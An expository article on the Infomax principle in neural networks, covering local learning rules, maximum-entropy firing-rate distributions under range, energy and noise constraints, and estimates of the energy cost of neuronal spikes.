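# Information-maximising local learning rules in neural networks: the Infomax principle, maximum-entropy firing rates and their limits

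## The Infomax principle and what makes a learning rule local

According to the Infomax principle, a neuron, or an artificial unit modelled on one, should turn its inputs into an output that carries as much information about those inputs as possible, given the noise and the limits on the unit's range or energy. In *Self-organization in a perceptual network* (1988), Linsker arrived at the principle by studying a layered model of the visual system. Researchers have since used it to predict how sensory neurons should respond and to train artificial networks without labelled examples.

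The information that Infomax maximises depends on the whole distribution of inputs and outputs. A learning rule is local if it adjusts each connection using only the signals available there, roughly the activity at its two ends and its own strength. Much of the research on Infomax examines how far local rules can maximise information, which cannot be determined from the signals at any single connection.

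### Entropy and mutual information

Information theory treats information as a reduction in uncertainty. If a unit's output Y takes the value y with probability p(y), the uncertainty about it is the entropy

H(Y) = −Σ p(y) log₂ p(y),

which comes out in bits. A fair coin has an entropy of one bit, and a coin that always lands heads has none. The conditional entropy H(Y|X) is the uncertainty about Y that remains, on average, for someone who already knows the input X. Subtracting one from the other gives the mutual information:

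I(X;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|X).

The measure is symmetric, so it also equals H(X) − H(X|Y), the amount by which seeing the output reduces uncertainty about the input.

If a unit copies an input that is 0 or 1 equally often, but noise randomly flips one output in ten, the output is still 0 half the time and its entropy H(Y) is one bit. When the input is known, the only remaining uncertainty is whether noise flipped the output, so the conditional entropy H(Y|X) is about 0.47 bits. The output therefore carries about 0.53 bits of information about the input. A unit that ignores its input and outputs 0 or 1 at random with equal probability also has an output entropy of one bit, but the mutual information between its input and output is zero.

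A further measure, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, compares two distributions p and q over the same outcomes:

D(p‖q) = Σ p(y) log₂ [p(y)/q(y)].

The Kullback–Leibler divergence between two distributions p and q is zero when they agree and positive otherwise, and swapping p and q generally changes its value. Mutual information is the average, over inputs, of the divergence between the distribution of outputs given each input and the overall distribution of outputs. In the noisy copier, an input of 0 raises the probability of outputting 0 from 0.5 to 0.9, a divergence of 0.53 bits, and an input of 1 does the same for an output of 1. Linsker's *Deriving Receptive Fields Using An Optimal Encoding Criterion* describes this divergence as the "surprise" of meeting the actual response when one expected the overall distribution, so Infomax maximises average surprise.

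### From redundancy to Infomax

The principle has its roots in the 1950s, when psychologists and physiologists took up information theory and noticed how predictable sensory input is. In *Some Informational Aspects of Visual Perception*, Attneave (1954) described a game in which people guessed whether each of the 4,000 cells in a simple picture of an ink bottle on a desk was black, white or brown, until they got it right. Blind guessing would produce about 4,000 errors, an average of one per cell, but six people made between 13 and 26 each. Attneave estimated that the picture held between 34 and 156 bits, against a maximum of 6,340. Errors clustered along contours, especially where they changed direction. Attneave suggested that a major function of perception is to remove some of this redundancy and encode the input more economically.

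The ink bottle example was contrived, with three flat colours and straight edges. Natural images are harder to predict, but they are also far from random.

Barlow (1961), in *Possible Principles Underlying the Transformations of Sensory Messages*, applied the idea to neurons, hypothesising that sensory relays recode their messages to reduce redundancy while losing little information. Barlow defined redundancy as the fraction of a channel's capacity that the messages leave unused. If messages carry H bits on average, last a time T and travel down a channel of capacity C, the redundancy is 1 − H/(CT). Later work on neural networks mostly uses "redundancy" for one source of this unused capacity, the information shared by several units.

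Barlow made the hypothesis definite by assuming noiseless fibres that either fire or stay silent in each short interval, and by letting the relay vary only the average number of impulses. Reducing redundancy then means sending the same information with fewer impulses. Barlow's example has two input fibres, A and B, and two output fibres. There are four possible input messages and 24 ways of pairing them one-to-one with output messages. The most common input should produce no impulses, and the rarest should produce an impulse in both outputs.

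Suppose that neither input fires in 70% of intervals, A fires alone in 15%, both fire in 13%, and B fires alone in 2%. The inputs then use 0.43 impulses per interval on average. Under Barlow's code the outputs use 0.32, and they still determine the input exactly. One of the output fibres fires whenever A and B differ, a feature that neither input fibre signals by itself. Barlow took this as a hint of how neurons might come to respond to complex features.

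Linsker, *Towards an Organizing Principle for a Layered Perceptual Network*, starts from earlier simulations in which a Hebb-type rule adjusted connections according to correlations in activity. Cells in successive layers came to respond to contrast and then to the orientation of edges, much as cells in the early visual pathway do. To explain this, Linsker found that a suitable version of the rule maximises the variance of a linear cell's output, subject to constraints, and that under certain conditions such a cell also preserves the most information about its input. The paper then proposes a more general principle, that connections from one layer to the next should develop so that the second layer's outputs convey as much information as possible about the first layer's, given processing noise and limits on, for instance, the range of connections and the processing power of each cell.

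Linsker's *An Application of the Principle of Maximum Information Preservation to Linear Systems* states the principle formally. Given a distribution of inputs and a set of allowed mappings, each with its noise, one chooses the mapping with the highest mutual information between input and output. The environment or the previous layer fixes the inputs, so only the mapping can change, whereas engineers computing a channel's capacity may re-encode the inputs to suit the channel. The principle does not require the input to be reconstructed from the output, and it provides no standard for judging a reconstruction. The original formulation also leaves out feedback from later layers to earlier ones, which is a substantial omission for a theory of the brain.

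Barlow's hypothesis reduces the output while preserving the information, whereas Linsker's principle increases the information within fixed limits. In practice the two can give very similar results. Linsker notes that Atick and Redlich, who sought to reduce redundancy subject to a limit on information loss, derived the same optimal linear filter as Infomax apart from the choice of constraint.

### When maximising output entropy is enough

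Mutual information is awkward to maximise directly, and many learning rules maximise output entropy instead. The definition shows when this is legitimate. If learning changes a parameter w, then

dI/dw = dH(Y)/dw − dH(Y|X)/dw.

The two goals require the same change in w only if the last term is zero, that is, if the noise term does not depend on what the unit learns.

Suppose the output is Y = g(X; w) + N, where the noise N is independent of both the input X and w. Once X is known, the only uncertainty left in Y is the noise, so H(Y|X) = H(N), a constant. This holds for noise of any size, provided one measures the entropy of the noisy output. If the noise is also small, that entropy is close to the entropy of the noise-free response g(X; w), which is much easier to work with. The small-noise limit assumes both that the noise is independent of X and w and that it is small. The algorithm in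 Bell and Sejnowski, *A Non-linear Information Maximisation Algorithm that Performs Blind Separation*, uses a noiseless mapping and follows the gradient of output entropy alone.

Maximising output entropy is not equivalent to maximising mutual information if noise enters before the weight. Let Y = w(X + N). Doubling w adds one bit to both H(Y) and H(Y|X), so the mutual information does not change. A rule that maximised output entropy would keep increasing w, amplifying signal and noise equally without adding any information about X. Noise that grows with a neuron's firing rate also breaks the equivalence, and it changes which output distribution is best.

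The entropy of a continuous output also depends on the scale of measurement, because it is defined by an integral over the probability density instead of a sum over probabilities. A variable spread evenly between 0 and a has an entropy of log₂ a bits, which is zero if a is 1, one if a is 2, and minus one if a is ½. Recording a voltage in millivolts instead of volts adds about ten bits to its entropy without adding any information. Mutual information is unaffected, because a change of scale adds the same amount to H(Y) and H(Y|X). But the entropy of a continuous output has no maximum unless something limits that output.

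Mutual information can run away too, for a more physical reason. In the simplest of Linsker's linear models, noise of fixed variance B joins the output after the weights. A single unit with weight w and a Gaussian input of variance σ² then carries

I = ½ log₂(1 + w²σ²/B) bits.

Larger weights strengthen the signal relative to the noise, and once the signal is strong, each doubling of w adds nearly one more bit of information, without limit. Linsker first capped the sum of each cell's squared weights, but conceded that this cap was "quite arbitrary". He then turned to models with noise on the input lines and a fixed output variance, with the fixed variance representing a limited range of firing rates. In Bell and Sejnowski's network, each unit's S-shaped response keeps its output between 0 and 1; they point out that in a purely linear version the weights would grow without bound. A neuron's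 optimal output distribution depends on which constraint is chosen, since a limit on range and a limit on average firing rate lead to different optima.

One more result constrains what any such network can do. The data-processing inequality states that if Z depends on X only through Y, then

I(X;Z) ≤ I(X;Y).

The proof splits the information that Y and Z jointly carry about X in two ways: I(X;Y) + I(X;Z|Y) = I(X;Z) + I(X;Y|Z). I(X;Z|Y) is zero because Z adds no information about X once Y is known, and I(X;Y|Z) cannot be negative, so I(X;Z) cannot exceed I(X;Y). If the noisy copier feeds a second, identical copier, the final output differs from the original input 18% of the time, and the information drops from 0.53 bits to 0.32.

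In a feedforward network, no layer can carry more information about the stimulus than the layer before it, so Infomax at a later layer means limiting losses. A reversible, noiseless step loses no information. All 24 codes in Barlow's two-fibre example have the same mutual information, so only the number of impulses they use distinguishes them. Much of what might be credited to maximising information is due to the constraints.

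Barlow later used a form of the same argument against part of the original hypothesis. In *Redundancy reduction revisited*, Barlow (2001) notes that the human optic nerves contain about two million fibres, while the primary visual cortex alone probably has around a billion neurons. Capacity therefore seems to increase along the pathway, and since "information cannot be created", redundancy must increase too. Barlow concluded that the hypothesis was right that redundancy is important, as a source of knowledge about the environment, but wrong to emphasise compression.

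### What a synapse can know

Consider the connection from input j to unit i, with weight w_ij. The synapse has access to its input x_j, to the output y_i of the unit it feeds, and to its own weight. It may also receive a broadcast signal m that reaches many synapses at once, such as the concentration of a neuromodulator. A local learning rule uses nothing else:

Δw_ij = F(x_j, y_i, w_ij, m).

*Learning by Steering the Neural Dynamics* (2025) defines local plasticity in much the same way, as depending on the activity of the neurons on either side of the synapse and possibly a global signal. Rules that include the global signal are called three-factor rules. *The Forward-Backward Disconnect* (2026) explains that these rules can convey information about reward or error without sending a gradient backwards through the network.

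Backpropagation, the standard method for training deep networks, does not fit this form. It changes a weight in proportion to x_j δ_i, where the error signal for a unit in a hidden layer is

δ_i = g′(u_i) Σ_k w_ki δ_k.

Here u_i is the unit's summed input, g′ is the slope of its response, and the sum runs over the units k that it feeds. The first factor is available locally, but the sum depends on the weights of synapses elsewhere and on the errors of other units, which depend on every later layer. A brain that ran this algorithm would need a feedback pathway whose weights exactly matched those of the forward pathway, a difficulty known as the weight transport problem.

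The meaning of "local" varies between papers. *NeuroTrain* (2026), a survey of learning rules for spiking networks, includes rules that use information from a whole neuron or layer, and treats locality as a constraint on algorithms instead of a claim about biology. In *A method to automatically discover symbolic local learning rules*, Perin, Anselmi and Deny (2026) treat locality as a matter of degree, where a purely local rule uses information only from its own layer and less local rules also use information from one or more later layers.

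Their results give some idea of how much accuracy a local rule loses. They trained a three-layer network to classify digits from a single row of pixels, using a newly discovered rule that updated the first layer using only information from that layer and its neighbour. The network reached 67% accuracy, compared with 71% for backpropagation and 63% when the first layer kept its random starting weights. Fixing the first layer to the principal components of the data, which a classical local rule can find without labels, gave 68%. The task is tiny, so the exact differences mean little, but the older unsupervised method did about as well as the new rule.

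The classical rules are built on a product of two activities. Hebbian learning strengthens a connection when the activities at its two ends occur together:

Δw_ij = η x_j y_i,

where η is a small learning rate. Left to itself the rule is unstable. In a linear unit with one input, y = wx, so each step changes w by ηwx², and a weight of either sign moves further from zero. Practical versions add a decay term that holds the weights in check. Anti-Hebbian learning reverses the sign, Δw_ij = −η x_j y_i, and weakens a connection when the two activities coincide. Between two units in the same layer it has a useful effect. If their outputs tend to rise together, the connection between them becomes inhibitory and pushes the outputs apart, which reduces the redundancy between them.

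Such rules attracted people interested in Infomax because a Hebbian rule raises the variance of a unit's output, and for Gaussian signals with fixed output noise, higher variance means more information. Anti-Hebbian connections also reduce redundancy between neighbouring units. But the gradient of the information can also contain terms that no synapse could compute. For a single unit, Bell and Sejnowski's rule consists of an anti-Hebbian term and the term 1/w, which keeps the weight from shrinking to zero, and both are local. For a whole layer, 1/w becomes the inverse of the transposed weight matrix, and to compute one entry of that inverse, a synapse would need access to the other weights in the layer.

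## How limits on range and energy set the best output distribution

In the small-noise limit, where maximising output entropy also maximises information, one calculation gives the best output distribution for each constraint on a neuron. It also shows how a neuron could get the most information per unit of energy, which usually means firing less often than it would to carry the most information overall.

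### The maximum-entropy distributions

Suppose a limit fixes the average of some function c(y) of the output at a value C. For an energy budget, c(y) could be the energy needed to produce the output y. The task is to find the density p(y) with the highest entropy, given that the average of c is C and that the probabilities add up to one. The method of Lagrange multipliers attaches each condition to the entropy with an unknown coefficient:

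L = −∫ p ln p dy − β(∫ c p dy − C) − α(∫ p dy − 1).

Natural logarithms keep the algebra short and give entropy in nats, where one nat is about 1.44 bits. At the maximum, a small change in p at any value of y leaves L unchanged, so

−ln p(y) − 1 − βc(y) − α = 0.

Solving for p gives

p(y) = e^(−βc(y)) / Z, with Z = ∫ e^(−βc(y)) dy.

Z makes the probabilities add up to one, and β is chosen to give the right average. In physics this is the Boltzmann distribution, with c as energy and Z as the partition function. Balasubramanian, Kimber and Berry derive it in *Metabolically Efficient Information Processing* for a noiseless code whose symbols use different amounts of energy.

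The calculation so far shows only that the entropy is stationary at p. To show that it is a maximum, take any other distribution q that meets the same conditions. Because ln p(y) is a constant minus βc(y), and c has the same average under both distributions, the Kullback-Leibler divergence D(q‖p) equals H(p) − H(q). This divergence is never negative, so q cannot have more entropy than p.

If the only limit is that the output must lie between 0 and y_max, there is no energy term and the exponential factor disappears. The best density is then uniform over that range, with value 1/y_max.

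For a firing rate r that cannot be negative and has a fixed mean μ, c(r) = r and the solution is the exponential distribution:

p(r) = (1/μ) e^(−r/μ).

Rates near zero are the most common, and the probability falls by a factor of e, about 2.7, each time the rate increases by μ. Tsubo, Isomura and Fukai (2012) derive both results in *Power-Law Inter-Spike Interval Distributions Infer a Conditional Maximization of Entropy*. They regard a uniform distribution of firing rates as biologically unrealistic. They justify the fixed mean by arguing that if each spike uses about the same energy at any rate, total energy use is roughly proportional to the number of spikes. Their recordings from rat cortex fit the exponential prediction poorly.

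A real neuron has both a maximum rate and an energy budget. The density is then an exponential cut off at r_max:

p(r) = λe^(−λr) / (1 − e^(−λr_max)),

where λ satisfies 1/λ − r_max/(e^(λr_max) − 1) = μ. Take a neuron that can fire at up to 100 spikes per second but can afford an average of only 20. The equation gives λ ≈ 0.048, which makes rates near zero about 120 times as likely as rates near the maximum. Compared with a uniform distribution, whose mean would be 50, the neuron saves 60% of its spikes and loses about 0.9 bits of entropy. Removing the ceiling would gain it only about 0.01 bits, because an exponential distribution with a mean of 20 rarely reaches 100 anyway. If the neuron could afford an average of 50 or more, the energy budget would make no difference and the uniform distribution would be best.

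The last standard case fixes the variance σ² around a mean m. With c(y) = (y − m)², the density is proportional to e^(−β(y − m)²), a Gaussian with β = 1/(2σ²) and an entropy of ½ log₂(2πeσ²) bits. A uniform distribution with the same variance has about a quarter of a bit less entropy. A Gaussian allows values of any sign and size, so it suits the idealised signals in Linsker's linear models better than it suits firing rates. A linear unit with Gaussian inputs has a Gaussian output whatever its weights, so learning cannot improve the shape of its output distribution.

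### Fitting the response curve to the inputs

A unit's outputs depend on its inputs, so it needs a suitable response curve y = g(x) to reach a target distribution. Suppose the curve rises steadily. Inputs in a small interval dx then produce outputs in a corresponding interval dy, and the two intervals have the same probability:

p_Y(y) dy = p_X(x) dx.

For a uniform output, p_Y(y) is 1/y_max. The slope of the curve is therefore g′(x) = y_max p_X(x), and integrating gives

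g(x) = y_max F(x),

where F(x) is the cumulative distribution of the inputs, the fraction that are no larger than x. An input larger than 80% of the others should produce 80% of the maximum output. The curve is steepest where inputs are most common, so the unit separates common inputs well and lumps rare ones together. Image processing uses the same method, under the name histogram equalisation, to improve the contrast of photographs.

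Atick (1992), in *Could information theory provide an ecological theory of sensory processing?*, explains the result using a neuron with only a few distinguishable response levels. If the neuron is too sensitive, many inputs drive it to its maximum, and it cannot distinguish between them. If it is not sensitive enough, it rarely uses its higher levels and distinguishes poorly between weak inputs. Using every level equally often avoids both problems.

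Laughlin (1981), in *A Simple Coding Procedure Enhances a Neuron's Information Capacity*, tested the prediction on large monopolar cells, which receive signals from the photoreceptors in a fly's compound eye. These cells respond to contrast, the difference between the light at a point and the local average, divided by that average. Laughlin scanned dry woodland and lakeside vegetation horizontally to find out which contrasts a fly meets, and calculated their cumulative distribution. Laughlin then adapted the cells to a steady light and recorded their responses to sudden increases and decreases in brightness. According to Atick, the average responses lay very close to the cumulative curve.

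The match is impressive because the shape of the predicted curve came from measurements of scenery, not from a fit to the cells. But the conditions favour the theory. Atick notes that the analysis assumes bright light, where noise matters little, and the cells signal with graded voltages, so a limit on spikes does not apply to them. Laughlin measured the response curve but did not record how often the cells used each level while a fly was looking at natural scenes. If the same curve holds under those conditions, the cells use the levels equally often.

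The method extends to other targets. If G is the cumulative distribution of the target, the response curve should satisfy G(g(x)) = F(x). For an exponential target this gives

g(x) = −μ ln(1 − F(x)).

The median input then produces an output of 0.69μ, and an input larger than 99% of the others produces 4.6μ. If the inputs are Gaussian, the input-output curve keeps getting steeper, whereas the curve for a uniform target flattens at both ends. Real neurons' output would have to stop rising at some maximum rate. Neurons could approach an exponential target by adjusting their own excitability, without changing any synapses.

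A layer of units needs an extra step, because signals that individually have the right distribution may still carry some of the same information. Atick first converts the inputs into independent signals, then passes each one through its own cumulative curve. For two correlated Gaussian inputs with equal variance, the sum and the difference are independent. If the correlation is 0.8, the standard deviation of the sum is three times that of the difference, so the difference needs three times the gain. Finding independent signals is much harder when the inputs are not Gaussian.

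*Adaptation Properties Allow Identification of Optimized Neural Codes* (2020) measures neural activity on a scale where equal steps are equally easy to tell apart. On this scale, a code adapted to uniformly distributed stimuli uses response levels unequally if and only if some constraint limits neural activity. This result holds for a broad class of objectives, including ones other than information, so equal use of levels is weak evidence for Infomax in particular and better evidence that activity is under little constraint.

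### Spending a fixed number of spikes

Neurons that fire spikes produce whole numbers of them, so the best distribution at a fixed mean is a discrete version of the exponential, the geometric distribution. Each additional spike multiplies the probability by the same factor q:

P(n) = (1 − q)qⁿ, with q = μ/(1 + μ).

If a neuron fires one spike per interval on average, q is ½. It is silent in half the intervals, fires once in a quarter of them, twice in an eighth, and so on. Identifying a count of n spikes takes n + 1 bits, so the average is exactly 2 bits.

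A Poisson distribution with the same mean has an entropy of about 1.88 bits. Choosing 0, 1 or 2 with equal probability also uses one spike on average, but its entropy is only about 1.58 bits. The geometric code has higher entropy because it uses silence more often, which leaves more spikes for occasional large counts. Treves, Panzeri and colleagues (1999) point out that this argument applies to a noiseless code, where every count reliably stands for a different message. They mention it because some researchers had taken roughly exponential firing rates in the visual cortex as a sign of efficiency.

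### The most information per unit of energy

So far the budget has been fixed in advance, but a neuron might be more efficient with a smaller one. A geometrically distributed spike count with mean μ has an entropy of log₂(1 + μ) + μ log₂(1 + 1/μ) bits. At a mean of 1, this is 2 bits per spike. At a mean of 0.1, the entropy is only 0.48 bits, or 4.8 bits per spike. Entropy per spike keeps rising as the mean falls, so if a neuron used no energy while silent, the most efficient neuron would hardly ever fire.

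A neuron uses energy even at rest, which Barlow's economy of impulses left out. Levy and Baxter (1996), in *Energy Efficient Neural Codes*, included this resting energy and found that the codes with the greatest capacity are generally not the most energy-efficient. As energy requirements rose, the most efficient average firing rate fell, both for binary neurons and for neurons with graded outputs. *The effect of inhibition on rate code efficiency indicators* credits this work with popularising the idea of energy-efficient coding, and notes that its low optimal firing rates resemble those typical of living brains.

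Whether an animal should maximise information within an energy budget or information per unit of energy depends on what it is doing. Balasubramanian and colleagues give the example of a cheetah chasing a gazelle. The cheetah needs information at a certain rate and should use as little energy as possible to get it. An animal exploring at leisure can choose its own rate, so it should choose the one that uses the least energy per bit.

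The second problem has a neat solution. For discrete symbols with costs E_j, the Boltzmann distribution has an entropy of

H = βE + ln Z

nats, where E is the average cost. A slightly larger budget adds β nats for each extra unit of energy. The ratio H/E peaks when this marginal return equals the average return, that is, when β = H/E. Substituting this into the equation for H gives ln Z = 0, so Z = 1. Each symbol then has probability e^(−βE_j), and the information it conveys is proportional to its cost.

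Take a neuron that either fires once or stays silent in each interval, where silence costs 1 and a spike costs 10. If x is the probability of silence, the condition Z = 1 becomes

x + x¹⁰ = 1.

The solution is x ≈ 0.835, so the best firing probability is about 0.165. Each interval then carries 0.65 bits and uses 2.49 units of energy on average, or 0.26 bits per unit. A neuron that fires in half the intervals carries 1 bit per interval but uses 5.5 units on average, or only 0.18 bits per unit. At the optimum, a spike conveys 2.6 bits and a silent interval conveys 0.26, so the information each conveys is proportional to the energy it uses.

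The optimum depends on how much more an interval with a spike costs than a silent one:

| Cost of an interval with a spike (silent interval = 1) | Best firing probability | Bits per unit of cost at the best probability | Bits per unit of cost at probability 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.38 | 0.69 | 0.67 |
| 10 | 0.165 | 0.26 | 0.18 |
| 100 | 0.033 | 0.049 | 0.020 |

A neuron should maximise entropy if a spike uses no more energy than silence. But if an interval with a spike uses 100 times as much energy as a silent one, firing in half of the intervals wastes well over half the energy.

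Raising a neuron's baseline energy use affects the two problems differently. If the budget for signalling is fixed, using 10 more units of energy in every interval raises the total by 10 and leaves the best distribution unchanged. If the goal is to maximise information per unit of energy, the same increase changes the energy used in the example from 1 and 10 to 11 and 20, and the best firing probability rises from 0.165 to about 0.40, so a neuron with a higher baseline should fire more often. Multiplying all the energy values by the same factor leaves the most efficient distribution unchanged, but changes which distributions fit within a fixed budget.

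Balasubramanian and colleagues suggest that a count of n spikes uses 1 + bn units of energy, where 1 is the baseline and b is the energy each spike adds. If b is 1, the most efficient code is the geometric distribution with a mean of one spike, which carries 2 bits and uses 2 units of energy on average. If b is 10, the best mean falls to about 0.2 spikes.

Other models show the same dependence on baseline energy use. *Co-emergence of multi-scale cortical activities of irregular firing, oscillations and avalanches* uses a population version of Levy and Baxter's measure, in which n neurons that fire m spikes use nr + m units of energy, where r is the energy each neuron uses at rest. Schreiber (2002) reports a similar result for ion channels, the pores that let charged particles through a cell's membrane. The number of channels that gives the most information per unit of energy depends on the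 inputs and on how the energy used for signalling compares with the energy needed to build and maintain the system.

Information divided by energy is only one way to weigh the two. In *Determine Neuronal Tuning Curves by Exploring Optimum Firing Rate Distribution*, Han, Wang and Fan (2017) object that bits are on a logarithmic scale and energy is not. They replace I bits with 2^I − 1, and raise energy use to a power that sets its importance. Their numerical search, which includes random variation in spike counts, still finds that high baseline energy use flattens the best distribution of firing rates and low baseline use steepens it. The new measure changes the exact optimum, but baseline energy use moves it in the same direction. Koren and Panzeri's 2026 review, *Design principles for cost functions in optimal sensory coding*, describes a similar shift in work on response curves: neurons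 should use all their levels equally if energy is ignored, but favour low rates if its use is penalised.

### What spikes and resting cost

Predicting a firing rate from this theory requires knowing how much energy a neuron uses at rest and for each spike. Researchers usually measure this in molecules of ATP, which supply cells with energy. *The effect of inhibition on rate code efficiency indicators* uses figures of 0.342 billion ATP molecules per second for a resting neuron and about 0.71 billion per spike, so a spike uses about as much energy as two seconds of rest.

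These figures match an early energy budget for the rat neocortex, which assumed four spikes per second. According to *Synapses*, a review of the brain's energy use, that budget assigned 47% of the energy to the spikes themselves, 34% to the currents they cause in receiving neurons, and 13% to maintaining the resting state of neurons and glia, the supporting cells. The estimate for spikes was too high because it was based on the giant axons of squid. In vertebrate axons, sodium entry overlaps less with potassium exit, so less charge is wasted. *Cerebral blood flow and energy demand* reports that sodium entry during a spike is only 25% above the theoretical minimum.

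*Energetic Constraints Produce Self-sustained Oscillatory Dynamics in Neuronal Networks* summarises a revised budget of about 0.119 billion ATP per spike and a total of 2.22 billion per neuron per second. Spikes account for about 20% of this total and their effects on receiving neurons for 50%. *Sensory Adaptation in the Whisker-Mediated Tactile System* cites a much higher figure of 2.4 billion ATP per spike, from Lennie's work in 2003. The figures are not directly comparable because only some include the effects on receiving neurons.

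The ratio of spiking to resting energy use also depends on the length of the interval, because energy use at rest adds up over time while each spike uses a fixed amount. With intervals of 10 milliseconds, 0.342 billion ATP per second for rest and 0.71 billion per spike, the two-symbol model gives an optimal rate of about 1.9 spikes per second. Intervals of 1 millisecond raise it to 2.8. With 10-millisecond intervals, Lennie's higher estimate of the energy per spike lowers it to about 0.7, and the revised energy budget, including the effects on receiving neurons, allows at most about 5. *Energetic Constraints* gives typical mean rates of 1.5 to 4 spikes per second in rodents. The theory therefore predicts rates of the right order of magnitude, but the energy measurements are too uncertain for the agreement to be a strong test. The model also treats every spike time as noiseless, which makes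 rare, precisely timed spikes look more useful than they may be.

Estimates of how many neurons can be active at once vary just as widely. Ramos, SaCouto and Wichert (2026), in *Binary Sparse Codes*, cite a limit of around 15% from the early budget and well under 1% from Lennie's. They also cite estimates that a chemical synapse uses around 10,000 ATP molecules to transmit each bit, while sending a bit in spikes uses between one and ten million. Most accounts agree that sending information in spikes takes a lot of energy, but they disagree about how much.

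### Charging for change, and costs that follow from the code

The models above charge for activity itself. Vastola and Gershman (2026), in *Temporal Smoothness Constraints on Efficient Neurobiological Codes Imply Temporal Specialization*, also charge for changes in it. They argue that a neuron needs more ion channels to respond quickly, which makes both resting and spiking more expensive. In their model, each unit weights the recent history of a stimulus with a filter φ(t), and its cost is

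(τ²/2) ∫ [a(t)φ′(t)² + b(t)φ(t)²] dt,

where τ is the unit's natural time scale. The second term is the usual charge for activity. The first penalises filters that change quickly, and slow units pay more.

When information matters far more than energy, the best filters do not overlap, and the slowest unit should represent the most slowly varying feature. Suppose there is no penalty on activity and the penalty on change is constant over time. One filter should then be flat, which incurs no penalty, and the next should be half a cycle of a cosine. If one unit is three times as slow as another, assigning the cosine to the slower unit incurs nine times the penalty of assigning it to the faster one. When energy matters more, it can be best for both units to use the same slow filter, even though they carry redundant information. The penalty on change therefore determines which unit should carry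 which feature, which limits on each unit's output distribution do not determine. The derivation assumes linear units and random stimuli with no structure over time, so it does not yet show that real neurons divide their work this way for this reason.

In Vafaii and Yates (2026), *Metabolic cost of information processing in Poisson variational autoencoders*, a cost appears without anyone adding it. A variational autoencoder is a network that encodes each input as random variables and learns to reconstruct the input from them. Its training objective adds the reconstruction error to the divergence between the code for a given input and a prior, the distribution that the model expects before it receives the input. Most such networks use Gaussian variables. If the variables are instead Poisson spike counts, with a prior rate λ₀ that the input multiplies by a factor d, the divergence is

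λ₀(d ln d − d + 1).

Doubling a rate from 1 to 2 spikes carries a penalty of 0.39 nats, and doubling it from 10 to 20 carries ten times that. For a Gaussian variable, the penalty for shifting the mean depends only on the size of the shift and the prior variance, so it is the same for a shift from 0 to 1 as for one from 1,000 to 1,001.

Vafaii and Yates trained both kinds of network on small patches of natural images and varied the weight on the divergence. In the Poisson networks, a greater weight reduced average activity by nearly a factor of 100 and silenced more units. In Gaussian networks that set negative values to zero, activity hardly changed, and the proportion of zeros levelled off at about half. The two kinds reconstructed images about equally well when they had the same proportion of zeros.

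However, the divergence is an incomplete measure of energy use. It penalises changes from the expected rate, and the penalty rises with that rate. It is zero when d is 1, so a unit that always fires at its prior rate incurs no penalty for its spikes, however high the rate. A real neuron would also use energy on spikes that carry no information. The reconstruction error separately penalises such a unit, because the variance of a Poisson count rises with its mean and adds noise to the reconstructed image.

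## How noise changes the best output distribution

A Poisson spike count with a mean of 10 has an entropy of about 3.7 bits, all of it noise if the stimulus does not affect the count. A neuron that stays silent for half the stimuli and fires exactly ten spikes for the rest has an output entropy of only one bit, but that bit tells us which half the stimulus came from.

The distributions in the previous section maximise information only if the noise entropy H(Y|X) stays the same whichever outputs the neuron uses. Poisson noise entropy rises with the firing rate, because the variance of the spike count equals its mean. Using high rates more often can therefore increase the noise entropy more than the output entropy.

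### Small noise that depends on the output

Let each stimulus produce a mean output m, with Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ(m) around it. Once the stimulus is known, the remaining entropy is log₂[√(2πe) σ(m)] bits. If the noise is small, the entropy of the noisy output is close to that of m itself, so

I ≈ −∫ p(m) log₂[√(2πe) σ(m) p(m)] dm.

The probabilities must add up to one, which again requires a Lagrange multiplier α. At the maximum,

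−ln p(m) − ln σ(m) − 1 − α = 0,

and therefore

p(m) = 1/(Zσ(m)), with Z = ∫ dm/σ(m).

In the best distribution, the density of mean outputs is inversely proportional to the noise, so an output with twice the noise should occur half as often. The uniform distribution is best only if the noise is constant. The logarithm of the noise plays the same role as energy use in the earlier calculation, except that its coefficient is always one.

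Substituting this density into the first equation gives I = log₂(Z/√(2πe)). Z is the range of outputs measured in standard deviations of the noise, and each doubling of Z adds one bit. *Predictions for and lack of maximal information transmission in the neuromuscular junction* (Goldfein and Marzen, 2026) uses the same results.

For Poisson noise, σ(m) = √m. If the mean count cannot exceed A, the best density is

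p(m) = 1/(2√(Am)),

and the response curve that produces it is g(x) = A F(x)², where F is the cumulative distribution of the inputs. The median stimulus should produce only a quarter of the maximum output, instead of half. The average output is A/3 instead of A/2, so the neuron fires a third fewer spikes than it would with a uniform distribution, even without an energy budget.

The uniform distribution has 0.44 bits more entropy in its mean outputs than the best distribution, but its noise entropy is 0.72 bits higher, so it carries 0.28 bits less information. The best distribution carries ½ log₂(2A/(πe)) bits, or about 2.3 bits if A is 100. The neuron needs four times as many spikes to gain one more bit.

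An energy budget multiplies the density by e^(−βm), as before. With Poisson noise and no ceiling, the median output should then be 0.45 times the mean, compared with 0.69 times for the exponential distribution, because the noise and the energy budget both make low rates more likely.

Other kinds of noise can favour high outputs too. Goldfein and Marzen consider the junction between nerve and muscle, where a chemical transmitter opens receptors in the muscle. If N receptors open independently with probability p, the variance of the number open is Np(1 − p). This variance is smallest when nearly all receptors are shut or nearly all are open, so the best output density is highest at both ends of the range. With about 10,000 receptors, the junction could carry roughly 6 bits.

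Here the receptors fix the response curve, so the nerve can maximise information only by changing how often it produces each concentration of transmitter. Goldfein and Marzen compared the predicted concentrations with estimates from fruit fly larvae and found very little agreement, with most of the estimates far lower than predicted.

The mismatch may be partly due to how the transmitter concentration was estimated. The estimate is about 0.3 millimolar when all 50 sites release at once, whereas the two types of receptor are half open at 3.4 and 5.9 millimolar. But it assumes that the transmitter spreads over the whole junction, so concentrations close to an active site could be much higher. The result is evidence against Infomax at this junction, but not strong evidence.

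### When the neuron can fire only a few spikes

A neuron that fires at up to 100 spikes per second has a mean count of at most 2 spikes in a 20-millisecond window. The small-noise formula then gives negative information, which is impossible. At a maximum mean count of 15, the formula gives 0.91 bits, which is still too low because the neuron could send almost exactly one bit by using only silence and its maximum rate.

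The solution for strong noise came from optical communication, where a detector counts photons instead of spikes. Shamai (1990), in *Capacity of a pulse amplitude modulated direct detection photon channel*, found that with a limit on peak power, the most informative signal uses a discrete set of light intensities. Nikitin, Stocks and colleagues (2008), in *Neural Population Coding is Optimized by Discrete Tuning Curves*, applied the result to a neuron with Poisson noise. A neuron has no control over its stimuli, so its optimal response curve is a staircase, where all stimuli within a certain range produce the same firing rate.

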